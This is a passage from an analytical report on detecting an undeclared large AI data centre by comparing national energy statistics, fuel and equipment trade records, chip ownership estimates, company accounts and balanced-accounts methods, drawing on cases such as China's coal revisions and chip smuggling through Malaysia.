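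The reports also arrive late. China submitted its 2021 inventory in December 2024. It told other governments, in answers collected in UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), that its statistics take too long to compile for it to report sooner. Reports are due only at the end of each even-numbered year. With the same three-year delay, the emissions of a data centre that opened in early 2026 would first appear in the report due at the end of 2030. The largest AI sites currently take less than two years to build, so the state could have opened another by then.

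Foreign estimates of a country's emissions would not reliably get around these problems. Two foreign institutions could disagree about China's emissions by far more than any hidden data centre would emit, even if both started from honest data. According to *Behind the Data* (2023), a report by the Chinese research institute iGDP, foreign estimates of China's energy-related CO2 for 2014 ranged from 1.3% (the IEA's) to 19.3% (the EIA's) above the official figure. iGDP attributes the differences mainly to methods, such as which activities each institution counted and how much energy it assumed a tonne of coal contains.

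### Errors in China's coal figures

China's coal statistics are the best-documented case of a large country's fuel accounts failing these checks. Sinton (2001), in *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics*, examined the figures for the late 1990s, when many small mines did not report their output. Between 1996 and 1999, reported energy production fell by 18% and reported use by 6%, while the government reported strong economic growth.

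Sinton first compared coal supply with coal use. China reported using 195 million tonnes more coal than it mined in 1999, and 175 million tonnes more in 2000. It also exported 99 million tonnes more than it imported over the period, so imports could not have filled the gap. Shrinking stockpiles could have supplied roughly that amount, which left 370 million tonnes, about 15% of the coal used in the two years, with no recorded source.

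Sinton then compared coal with electricity and industrial output. Output was rising in most energy-intensive industries, and electricity use was rising with it, but reported coal use fell. Household electricity use grew as expected, but reported household coal use dropped suddenly after 1996, even in the countryside, where few homes had gas to cook with. He judged that the electricity figures were probably sound and that the statisticians were undercounting coal.

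As a rough test of the likely cause, he assumed that half of the 46,000 mines closed by the end of 2000 had reopened, and that each produced 8,000 tonnes a year. Their combined output would have been about 183 million tonnes, close to the annual gap. Liu Xueyi and Liu Anhua of the China Energy Research Association reached similar figures, estimating unreported output at 52 million tonnes in 1998, 225 million in 1999 and 260 million in 2000, according to China Brief's *China's Botched Coal Statistics*.

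Comparing coal supply with use could not reveal the part of the error that affected both figures. China Brief reports that local governments, which wanted the mines' tax revenue, understated both the coal their areas produced and the coal they used. Researchers at China's Energy Research Institute found some of the missing consumption by using engineering data to estimate how much coal the country's equipment would need. Their estimate for 1998 was about 155 million tonnes above the official figure. The environment agency's sulphur dioxide inventory did not help, because the agency relied heavily on the same coal statistics to compile it.

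The statistics bureau took years to correct its figures. At first it defended them, citing efficiency gains and changes in the economy. In February 2006 it raised its figures for energy use in 2001–2004 by between 2% and 6%, with little publicity. When China Brief described the revision later that year, it was still unclear when the bureau would correct its figures for the late 1990s.

In May 2015 the bureau published a larger correction, revising its energy totals for every year since 2000 without explaining the changes. Its third economic census, in 2013, had given it better data on small and medium-sized firms. The EIA calculated that coal use in 2000–2013, measured by energy content, was up to 14% higher than previously reported, and coal production up to 7% higher. Reported coal use for 2012 rose from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum*.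 The extra 600 million tonnes could have powered about 160 data centres of 1 GW for a year.

International tables had already contained a sign of the error. The IEA's *Special data release with revisions for People's Republic of China* (2015) compares its coal balance for 2012 before and after the revision:

| Coal in 2012 (million tonnes) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 3,686 | 3,917 | +231 |
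| Recorded use | 3,414 | 3,850 | +436 |
| Supply without a recorded user | 272 | 68 | −204 |

Before the revision, 272 million tonnes of coal had no recorded user. The coal had gone mainly to ordinary industry, and the IEA moved most of it there once it had the census results. A careless government that reported its mining honestly but hid a fleet of power stations would leave the same kind of gap, so a verifier who took this one as evidence of secret power stations would have made a false accusation.

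The table also shows how much a consistency check could have found. Recorded use rose by 436 million tonnes. Slightly less than half of this had been visible as a residual. The rest had been missing from both supply and use, so it could not be found from the old table and was only revealed by a census that went back to the firms. The corrected figure for 2012 took about three years to arrive, and the one for 2000 took about fifteen.

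Some newspapers asked whether China had hidden its coal use on purpose. Dialogue Earth argues that poor data collection was more likely, because the same revision raised the figures for non-fossil energy by an even larger percentage, and a government trying to look cleaner would have had little reason to understate its clean energy. This is a fair argument against a deliberate campaign to improve China's image, but local officials or factory owners may still have hidden coal use for their own reasons. Many small steel mills and mines had been built without official approval, so their owners had good reason not to report the coal they burned.

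*The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan et al., 2012) calculated China's CO2 emissions from both its national and its provincial official energy data. For 2010, the provinces' total was 1.4 billion tonnes higher than the national figure, a difference about as large as Japan's annual emissions. Most of it came from different figures for the coal used in manufacturing and coal washing. The comparison could not show which set was wrong, and provinces sometimes have reasons to exaggerate their output. But the 2015 revision moved the national figures towards the provincial ones, and the EIA lists disagreement between the two among its likely reasons for the change.

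Guan and colleagues found the gap using only published tables, within about two years of the data year. They could do this only because the provinces and the national bureau had not agreed on a common set of figures. A central government hiding a data centre could order them to agree on one.

### Fuel that foreign sellers record

Imported fuel is easier to check, because the verifier can compare the importer's figures with the seller's customs records. If the countries exporting gas to the imaginary country together recorded 13.50 million tonnes and its government reported 12.87 million, the difference would be enough to run the secret data centre. Even unrecorded imports may leave evidence at the port where the fuel was loaded. In 1998, smugglers brought an estimated 8 to 12 million tonnes of oil products into China, or 4% to 6% of its reported oil use, according to Sinton. That much oil,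 burned in power stations, could have powered about five 1 GW data centres.

China's recent oil trade shows how a foreign record can be wrong. In 2024 Chinese customs recorded about 70 million tonnes of crude oil from Malaysia, about 1.4 million barrels a day. Malaysia produces only around half a million barrels a day and uses some of that. Most of the rest came from Iran, and some from Venezuela. Traders had moved this oil from one tanker to another near Malaysia and sold it as Malaysian to avoid American sanctions. Chinese customs have reported no crude from Iran since 2022.

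Anyone could see that the import figure was impossible by comparing it with Malaysia's output. Finding the real origin took more work. Tanker-tracking companies followed the cargoes using satellite images and the ships' radio signals, and identified vessels that had switched off or faked their signals.

China's apparent consumption can be right even if every origin label is false, because it depends on how much oil entered the country, not on where it came from. The false label does make China's figures harder to compare with sellers' records. Malaysia did not export that much of its own oil, and Iran has good reason to hide its sales. A verifier who compared countries two at a time would find a large surplus of "Malaysian" oil in China's figures with no matching export, and could easily mistake sanctions evasion for an error in the total. The verifier should instead add up all the cargoes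 that ships delivered, regardless of the origin listed in their papers. Records from a friendly or sanctioned seller deserve less weight, because the seller may be willing to falsify them too.

China was willing to publish an impossible figure year after year. The discrepancy was public, but that alone did not force a correction.

### Measurements of the air

Gases in the atmosphere provide a record of production that doesn't depend on government reports. The best-known case of using this record to detect undeclared production involves CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, and governments reported almost no production.

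In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had nevertheless risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from two stations downwind, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 concentrations spiked when the wind came from certain areas, and the researchers ran weather models backwards to estimate how much those areas were emitting. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Most of the new emissions came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

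This worked without anyone in China supplying or confirming a figure. Investigators and journalists also found foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level. But the study that located the increase came about six years after it began, and the measurements could identify only the region, not particular factories.

CO2 is much harder to use in this way. CFC-11 has no natural sources, and almost all legal emissions come from old foam and equipment, so a few thousand extra tonnes stand out. A coal-fed 1 GW data centre would add about 7.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year to Chinese fuel emissions of more than 10 billion tonnes, an increase of less than 0.1%. Plants and soils also exchange CO2 with the air. China's government estimates that the country's forests and other land absorbed a net 1,346 million tonnes in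 2021, about 180 times what the data centre would emit. A small error in that estimate would therefore hide the data centre.

In its answers collected by the UNFCCC, China said that its inventory team had compared the inventory with published estimates based on atmospheric measurements. The team found that these estimates varied more from year to year than the inventory did, and judged them too uncertain for regular use. China has an interest in playing down a method that could contradict its figures, but its judgement is reasonable for a national total.

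Measurements are more useful when a verifier suspects a particular place. Satellites have detected CO2 plumes from individual large power stations, and a verifier could compare a plant's plume with its reported output. But a satellite observes each plant only occasionally, and clouds often block the view. To estimate a year's emissions, the verifier has to assume that the plant ran similarly between observations.

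### Home-mined coal and power without fuel

China produces most of its fuel for electricity domestically. In 2025 it mined roughly nine-tenths of its coal at home and imported the rest, about 490 million tonnes. Even complete records from every foreign seller would cover only the imported coal. To check the rest, a verifier would have to rely on records from Chinese mines and railways, or observe them from above.

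Hydroelectric, nuclear, wind and solar plants cause a different problem, because their operation leaves no record of fossil fuel use or CO2 emissions. Thermal power stations produced roughly 6,300 of the 10,600 TWh that China generated in 2025, so about 40% of its electricity came from these other sources. (China's figure of 21.7% for the non-fossil share in 2025 is lower because it covers all energy use, including fuel for vehicles, furnaces and heating.) Nuclear plants use uranium, which international inspectors track in many countries, but hydroelectric, wind and solar plants have no fuel to count.

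The low-carbon share is growing quickly. China told other governments that renewable generation rose by 519.3 TWh in 2025, while electricity use rose by slightly less, 516.1 TWh. A 1 GW data centre would use 1.7% of the new renewable generation. If the state reported only 510.5 TWh of new renewable generation, it would have enough unreported electricity for the site, and its coal and emissions figures could stay true. The site could take the electricity from the grid, so it would not need its own wind farm.

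A verifier could use weather records to estimate how much the reported wind and solar farms should have produced, but it would be very difficult to make the estimate accurate to within 2% of one year's growth. The state could also report some of the electricity that went to the data centre as curtailed, meaning that it was never generated. Grid operators regularly curtail wind and solar farms by telling them to reduce their output when the network cannot use it. To test the claim, the verifier would need hourly records showing when the grid really had too much electricity, and the state controls those records.

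The value of the fuel check varies greatly between countries. Singapore generates about 95% of its electricity from gas and imports all of that gas, so its suppliers' records would cover nearly its whole power sector. Paraguay gets almost all of its electricity from dams, so a verifier would learn almost nothing from a fuel check about a load connected to the grid. The check could still help find a site that ran its own gas or diesel generators, because Paraguay would have to import the fuel.

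## Checking electricity against equipment trade and company records

Dams and solar farms burn no fuel, but they need turbines and panels, and a data centre that runs on them still needs transformers, cooling plant and chips. Many countries buy most of this equipment abroad, so customs offices in the exporting countries hold independent records of it. So do the manufacturers, which have orders, invoices and often maintenance contracts.

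### Counting the equipment

The Harmonized System codes below cover the main equipment for a data centre that draws a steady 500 MW. Their six digits mean the same thing in every country that uses the system. The amounts are rough.

| Equipment | Code | Amount for a 500 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines above 5 MW | 8411.82 | 500 MW plus spares, if the site burns gas |
| Solar panels | 8541.43 | 2,000–3,000 MW plus batteries, if it runs on sunlight |
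| Diesel generators above 375 kVA | 8502.13 | About 200 large units for backup |
| Transformers above 10,000 kVA | 8504.23 | 600,000 kVA or more |
| Chillers | 8418.69 | Enough to remove nearly 500 MW of heat |
| Processors, or servers containing them | 8542.31, 8471.50, 8471.80 | 300,000–500,000 H100s |

Manufacturers' order books are more detailed than customs data. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large gas turbines, and each knows the rating, serial number and buyer of the machines it sells. They also monitor many turbines remotely under service contracts, so they may know how many hours a machine has run. A verifier would need the companies' cooperation or a legal order to see this information. UN inspectors in the 1990s similarly needed foreign suppliers' help to trace Iraq's imports of bacterial growth media.

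Installed capacity sets an upper limit on generation, because no plant can run for more than 8,760 hours a year. This limit is too loose to help much with a large national grid. If China's coal plants had run at full power throughout 2024, they would have produced another 4,900 TWh, enough to run about 560 data centres of 1 GW each. The limit is much tighter for a site that generates its own power, or for a small country that has recently bought more turbines than its reported demand explains.

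A site cannot draw more power for long than its transformers can carry. But transformers last for decades, so the verifier has to add up many years of shipments and subtract the units that owners have scrapped, resold or kept as spares.

Large cooling equipment is a more specific clue. A 10 MW data centre may occupy only about 2,000 square metres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, yet it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, data centres use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels, so an order for a few would attract no attention.

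### A mirror comparison, step by step

Suppose the imaginary country with the secret 500 MW data centre imports all its gas turbines but omits the ones that power the site from its customs figures. A verifier compares the country's reported imports under customs code 8411.82 with other countries' reported exports to it.

| Step | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Exports to the country, as recorded by the countries that make turbines | 400 |
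| Plus turbines that a trading hub re-exported to it | 60 |
| Minus turbines that left in December and arrived the next January | 50 |
| Plus turbines that left the previous December and arrived this January | 30 |
| Expected arrivals, before freight | 440 |
| Plus freight and insurance at 5% | 22 |
| Expected imports | 462 |
| Reported imports | 312 |
| Unexplained | 150 |

If these turbines cost $300 per kilowatt, the missing $150 million would buy 500 MW of capacity, just enough for the data centre with no spare turbines.

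The freight adjustment is needed because most exporters value goods at their own border, while most importers include the cost of transport and insurance. The International Monetary Fund long assumed a difference of 10% and now assumes 6%. Chips cost far more per kilogram than turbines, so transport and insurance add a much smaller percentage to their value. Applying a flat 6% to $10 billion of chips could create or hide a gap of several hundred million dollars.

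Re-exports are harder to adjust for. When a turbine goes through a trading hub, customs in the country that made it may list either the hub or the final buyer as the destination. The verifier should add the hub's re-exports only if the hub is listed, or the same turbine will be counted twice. Hubs are important in the chip trade. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* describes Hong Kong as a re-export hub and reports that it imported $61.2 billion of processors in 2023, about a fifth of the world total and more than mainland China did.

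An importer can also report the right number of machines at a false price. Where both countries record the number or weight of the goods, the verifier should compare those as well as the prices.

### What research on mirror gaps has found

Economists have used mirror gaps to study smuggling and tax evasion for decades. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2004) compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded in 1998 with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. They matched 1,663 products, classified at the six-digit level, to their Chinese tax rates. Honest mistakes should be about equally common at every tax rate, so a gap that grows with the rate is evidence of evasion. They found that each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger.

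In 1996, for example, Chinese tax rates on similar kinds of furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap was 64% larger for the most heavily taxed kinds than for the least taxed. After China introduced uniform rates in 1997, that 64% difference shrank to about 3%.

Much of the evasion consisted of misclassifying goods. Gaps were larger when a similar product carried a lower tax, which suggests that importers were declaring the higher-taxed product as the lower-taxed one. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this, they found no evidence that importers were under-reporting the total quantity of goods. A state could similarly hide turbines by recording them as pumps or compressors. The verifier should therefore also check the trade codes for similar products, since a shortfall under one code may match a surplus under another.

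Individual gaps were very noisy. Hong Kong re-exported over five times as much to China as it exported directly, and Chinese customs seem to have sometimes confused the two. As a result, China recorded more imports, on average, than Hong Kong recorded direct exports. Even when the gaps were averaged at each tax rate, taxes explained only about a quarter of the variation. The pattern emerged because there were hundreds of products to compare. A verifier looking for one secret site may have only one or two product codes and a few years of data, which is much weaker evidence.

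A more recent gap concerns AI servers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This time the exporter's figure is too low. Exporters had reason to underreport because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025. Chinese importers had less reason to lie because selling the chips inside China is legal. A verifier should ask who would gain from a false entry before deciding which of two records to believe.

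American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates contained about 80,000 chips. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, which would draw roughly 170 MW with cooling and other equipment. They would fill a substantial data centre but provide only about a quarter of the computing capacity that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

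Records from a third country can help show where the goods came from. Taiwan, which assembles many AI servers, recorded $6.45 billion of graphics processors going to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The total for all of 2024 was $4.88 billion. The increase raised suspicions of smuggling, but Malaysia was also building many data centres, so the Taiwanese figures alone could not show whether processors were being smuggled.

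The absence of a gap between two countries' trade figures is even weaker evidence. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they intercepted another $12.2 million of servers, declared as electric components, as Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. If the sender and the receiver had used the same false description, the two countries' figures would have agreed. Even accurate declarations are hard to interpret because, as World Trade Atlas warns, the trade codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

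Gaps between these records can also have innocent causes. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. A verifier who saw only the exports might have looked for a secret site of nearly 1 GW, even though the stored chips were using no electricity.

### AI chips and their owners

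Chips are the hardest data-centre equipment to get from another supplier. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Chip designers also publish sales figures. In October 2025, Nvidia reported an expected backlog of $500 billion for its newest chips over 2025 and 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank.

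Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to work out how many of the world's AI chips have a known owner. They refer to 20.2 million "chips", but the figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's unit of capacity. The last column below applies their rule of thumb of about 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 16 GW |
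| China, as a single group | 1.12 | 1.1 GW |
| Other or unknown | 3.36 | 3.4 GW |
| Total | 20.2 | 20 GW |

These figures need updating. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its total for the "other" group, which had been about a million H100-equivalents too high because Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, the last group should be about 2.4 million. Later that month, Epoch AI added an estimate of the chips smuggled into China. The 1.12 million in the table is close to what China had bought legally or made itself, so it probably excludes smuggled chips.

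The total has also grown considerably. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and in the third quarter of 2026 shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents. If the stock has grown at the same rate since the end of 2025, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. If the same share still lacks a known owner, the "other" group would now include 5 to 7 million of these and draw several gigawatts.

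Most of these chips are probably not in secret data centres. Some belong to smaller cloud companies and other ordinary buyers whose purchases are too small to attract analysts' attention. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents would draw about 1 GW, as much as the computing equipment at New Carlisle. If the tracing succeeds, the chip count would rule out a secret site several times that size. A single state would have to own nearly all the missing chips to reach the limit.

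Ownership data also doesn't give a chip's location. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the 20.2 million. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips when the designer records the sale, which can be before the server is assembled and months before it runs. It also attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the company using them. It puts all of China's chips in one group, which is not much help if China is the suspected state, because the verifier wants to know how many are in undeclared sites.

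Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, but this is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate based on chips that left the legal supply chain (about 530,000) with one based on sales in China's grey market (about 700,000). The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists have discovered, which Epoch AI could only place between 10% and 80%. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, which would draw around 0.7 GW.

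Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden load, because a private company may have bought them illegally and installed them in an ordinary data centre whose electricity use appears correctly in the national figures. A state could also run a secret site on chips it bought legally. The verifier can compare the chip count with the declared data centres' electricity use to check whether those sites could account for all the chips.

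Estimates of China's total computing capacity illustrate the difficulty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The next day, a second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The match is weak confirmation, because the second writer already knew the first estimate and admitted to a good deal of guesswork. The total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which use no Chinese electricity. Federal Reserve (2026) economists more cautiously treat data on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound.

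### Company accounts, invoices and audits

Company records can connect the equipment to the electricity. Listed utilities usually report how much electricity they generated and sold, and listed coal miners report how much coal they sold. A verifier can add up these figures and compare them with the national totals, or check one company's sales against another's purchases. Data centre operators often report their capacity in megawatts or their spending on power. If an operator spends 760 million yuan a year on electricity at 0.38 yuan per kWh, it buys 2 TWh, which is an average load of about 228 MW. If it claims to run only 100 MW, it would have to explain the other 128 MW.

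Epoch AI already compares buyers' and sellers' accounts to work out who owns Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the customers using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with what each customer says it spent on buildings and equipment. The comparison led Epoch AI to raise its estimate of Meta's share. The method works well for large listed companies, which publish detailed accounts and face penalties for lying in them, but a ministry or an unlisted state company may publish nothing.

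Invoices make relabelling harder. If a utility bills a steelworks for electricity that went to a data centre, the steelworks has to record a cost for power it never received, and someone has to cover the bill. Its reported profit will fall unless it invents income. Auditors mainly check financial records, so the verifier needs an auditor who also checks what the electricity produced.

A physical count can show that imported equipment is missing from a company's sites. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. These imports included at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so, mostly of a recent type, would draw about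 90 MW. The count does not establish where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none to China.

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case relied on a similar comparison, alleging that the company buying the servers had nowhere near enough space to store or use them all. A verifier could likewise check whether any large chip buyer's declared buildings have enough power to run the chips it has bought.

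### Testing relabelled load against output

The main test for relabelling is to compare a sector's electricity use with its output. The table shows how much extra output each of four industries should have had if China had recorded the 8.76 TWh a year used by a 1 GW data centre under that industry. The electricity needs are typical values, and the last column uses approximate output for 2024.

| Product | MWh per tonne | Extra output expected | Share of China's output |
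|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 13.5 | 0.65 million tonnes | 1.5% |
| Cement | 0.09 | 97 million tonnes | 5% |
| Caustic soda | 2.4 | 3.7 million tonnes | 8% |
| Polysilicon | 55 | 0.16 million tonnes | 9% |

Of the four, aluminium is the easiest to use for hiding the load, because China's smelters already use so much electricity. The relabelled load would raise their average use from 13.5 to about 13.7 MWh per tonne, and individual smelters differ by more than that. In the imaginary country with 10 TWh of smelting, adding the hidden 4.4 TWh would raise the smelters' apparent use to over 19 MWh per tonne, far more than any modern smelter needs.

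Testing individual plants is much more effective than testing a whole industry. A smelter that makes a million tonnes of aluminium a year uses about 13.5 TWh, so attributing another 8.76 TWh to it would be implausible. To make the false consumption plausible, the state would have to spread it across dozens of smelters, some of which may belong to listed companies that publish their own output and energy use.

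The state could instead claim that the smelters made more metal. It would then have to explain where the extra metal went and where the raw materials came from. Making 0.65 million tonnes of aluminium requires about 1.25 million tonnes of alumina, which requires around 3 million tonnes of bauxite. China imports most of its bauxite, mainly from Guinea, so a false claim about a Chinese smelter could conflict with port records there. Caustic soda and cement would be safer choices for a false claim, because their raw materials (salt and limestone) are mostly domestic.

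A state might disguise a data centre as a cryptocurrency mine. If it claims to be mining Bitcoin, the verifier could ask it to identify the mine's earnings in Bitcoin's public ledger, which records every payment to a miner. At the level of competition in late 2025, a 500 MW mine with efficient machines would have earned about 11 bitcoins a day. The state might buy bitcoins and pass them off as mined, but it would have to arrange for real miners to send them directly to the supposed mine's accounts.

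Offices, shops and military bases have no comparable product, so a verifier can only estimate their consumption, much less precisely, from floor space, the number of employees or the weather. Changes in efficiency are a problem everywhere. A factory may use more electricity per tonne because it has replaced coal furnaces with electric ones, or because it is running at half capacity and still has to keep its equipment warm. The verifier should also check the plant's fuel use before accusing anyone of relabelling.

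### Falsified coal tests in China's carbon market

China opened a national carbon market for power companies in 2021. Companies needed permits for their CO2 emissions, which they calculated partly from laboratory tests of the carbon in their coal. Any plant without a valid test had to use a default of 33.56 kg of carbon per GJ, nearly 30% more than typical coal contains. Some companies had not tested their coal regularly and now had a strong financial reason to pretend they had.

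In March 2022 the environment ministry published inspection results that named four firms that had helped companies report their emissions, tested their coal or verified the reports. It accused one consultancy of altering test reports and showing clients how to prepare false coal samples. It criticised others for issuing unreliable test results or approving reports without checking them properly.

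The inspectors found the fraud by checking the evidence behind the reports, including laboratory records and coal samples. In a related case in Inner Mongolia that officials exposed in 2021, the copies filed with the government had altered dates and report numbers and lacked the scannable code linking to the original. Comparing the copies with the laboratory's originals was enough to expose them. The national energy balance would not have revealed the fraud, because the firms falsified the carbon content of the coal, not the amount burned or the electricity generated.

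Comparing the forged documents with records kept elsewhere exposed the forgeries, which is encouraging. But some of the market's professional verifiers, whose job was to catch such fraud, had approved false reports. The ministry could also enter plants and laboratories and, like BC Hydro, it wanted to find the truth. A foreign verifier facing a government that had ordered the fraud would have neither advantage.

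### Countries that make their own equipment

Foreign records are of little use for equipment that a country makes itself. China builds its own steam turbines, transformers, chillers and solar panels, and exports large numbers of them. A secret Chinese data centre could get everything except its chips from domestic factories, and no foreign customs office would record a shipment. If another country bought such equipment from China, Chinese customs data would provide an independent record, unless China was helping to hide the site.

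Even estimates of chip supplies depend partly on domestic data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Chips made in China never cross a border, so Epoch AI has to use production estimates for them. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) includes Huawei in its sales estimates but not China's smaller chip designers.

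Chinese production of AI chips is small for now. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Some of its memory comes from foreign stockpiles or smuggling, so even a Chinese chip may contain a part whose sale a foreign company recorded. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, and fewer Chinese chips will then depend on foreign suppliers.

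## Working out how large a load could escape notice

A hidden load leaves a gap between records, but so do ordinary mistakes. A verifier can detect the load only if its gap is clearly larger than the gaps in honest statistics. Stone (1984), in *Balancing the National Accounts*, attributes honest gaps to information that is partly incomplete, inconsistent and unreliable.

Electricity is easier to measure than most things in an economy, but its accounts don't balance either. Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone*, examined the hourly figures that European grid operators publish for each market zone. The two sides of a zone's balance sometimes differ by thousands of megawatts. No operator documents how uncertain its figures are.

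Errors come in two kinds, which behave very differently. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, a manual for nuclear accounting software, writes a measurement as:

- reported value = true value × (1 + random error + systematic error)

Random error changes with each measurement, so it mostly cancels out over many of them. Systematic error, or bias, stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. If a gas meter reads 0.5% high, the average of a thousand readings will be 0.5% high too. The standard error is the typical size of an error. About two-thirds of honest errors are smaller than one standard error, and about 95% are smaller than two.

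### Adjusting the records until they balance

*The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) introduced a way to reconcile figures that ought to agree. The statistician first estimates a standard error for every record, then looks for adjusted figures that satisfy all the balance identities while changing the originals as little as possible. To measure the change, they divide each adjustment by the record's standard error, square the results and add them up. This method, called weighted least squares, makes the largest changes to the least reliable records.

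With a single identity, each record's share of the residual is proportional to its squared standard error. The example below uses invented figures for a country that reports honestly and trades no electricity.

| TWh in the year | Reported | Standard error | Squared | Adjustment | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 100.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 99.75 |
| Use | 90.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 91.50 |
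| Losses | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 8.25 |

The residual is 1.5 TWh. Its standard error, the square root of the summed squares of the component errors, is 1.22 TWh, so the residual is about 1.2 standard errors from zero. Honest mistakes would leave a gap at least this large in the same direction about one year in nine, so this gap is no reason for suspicion.

For any number of identities, Egginton (1990), in *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*, gives the general formula:

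- x* = x − VAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹Ax

Here x is the list of reported figures and x* the balanced list. The matrix A contains the identities, so Ax is the list of residuals. V contains the squared standard errors and measures of how far the errors in different records move together. The formula works for large systems. *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom* (1984) reconciled 262 accounts this way, and *A Weighted Least Squares Error Hetero-functional Graph State Estimator* (Thompson and Farid, 2025) applied a version of it to the US coal, gas, oil and electricity systems.

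The difficult part is choosing the standard errors. Egginton describes British work that sorted records into three grades, with errors of under 3%, 3–10% and over 10%. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) assumed an error of 5% for large figures, and halted the calculation if any year's figure moved by more than 10%. Poor choices can make the adjusted figures less accurate than the raw data. In a simulation by Pirlet and colleagues, the raw data for six zones had a typical error of 146 MW. Weighted least squares with the correct standard errors reduced this to 135 MW, or to 115 MW when it also ruled out negative generation and flows. An older method whose weights did not suit the simulated errors raised the error to 287 MW.

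Bias is a more serious problem. Egginton simulated 500 sets of accounts for which he knew the true figures. Weights based on expert judgement recovered the true figures on average when the errors were purely random, but all the methods he tried did equally badly when the figures were also biased.

A lying government is an extreme source of bias. The imaginary country that omits a 4.4 TWh data centre reports 100 TWh both for generation and for use plus losses. A verifier's fuel calculation suggests that generation was 104.4 TWh, with a standard error of 1 TWh. If the other two figures have the same standard errors as in the table, least squares gives an estimate of 100.8 TWh. The squared adjustments, each divided by its squared standard error, add up to 16. Honest errors would produce a total this high only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the test shows that something is wrong.

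However, most of the adjustment falls on the fuel estimate, the only true figure of the three, because the two false figures agree with each other. A statistician cleaning honest data might well discard the fuel estimate as a mistake. A verifier should therefore use least squares to measure how badly the records disagree, not to decide which to believe.

### Material unaccounted for

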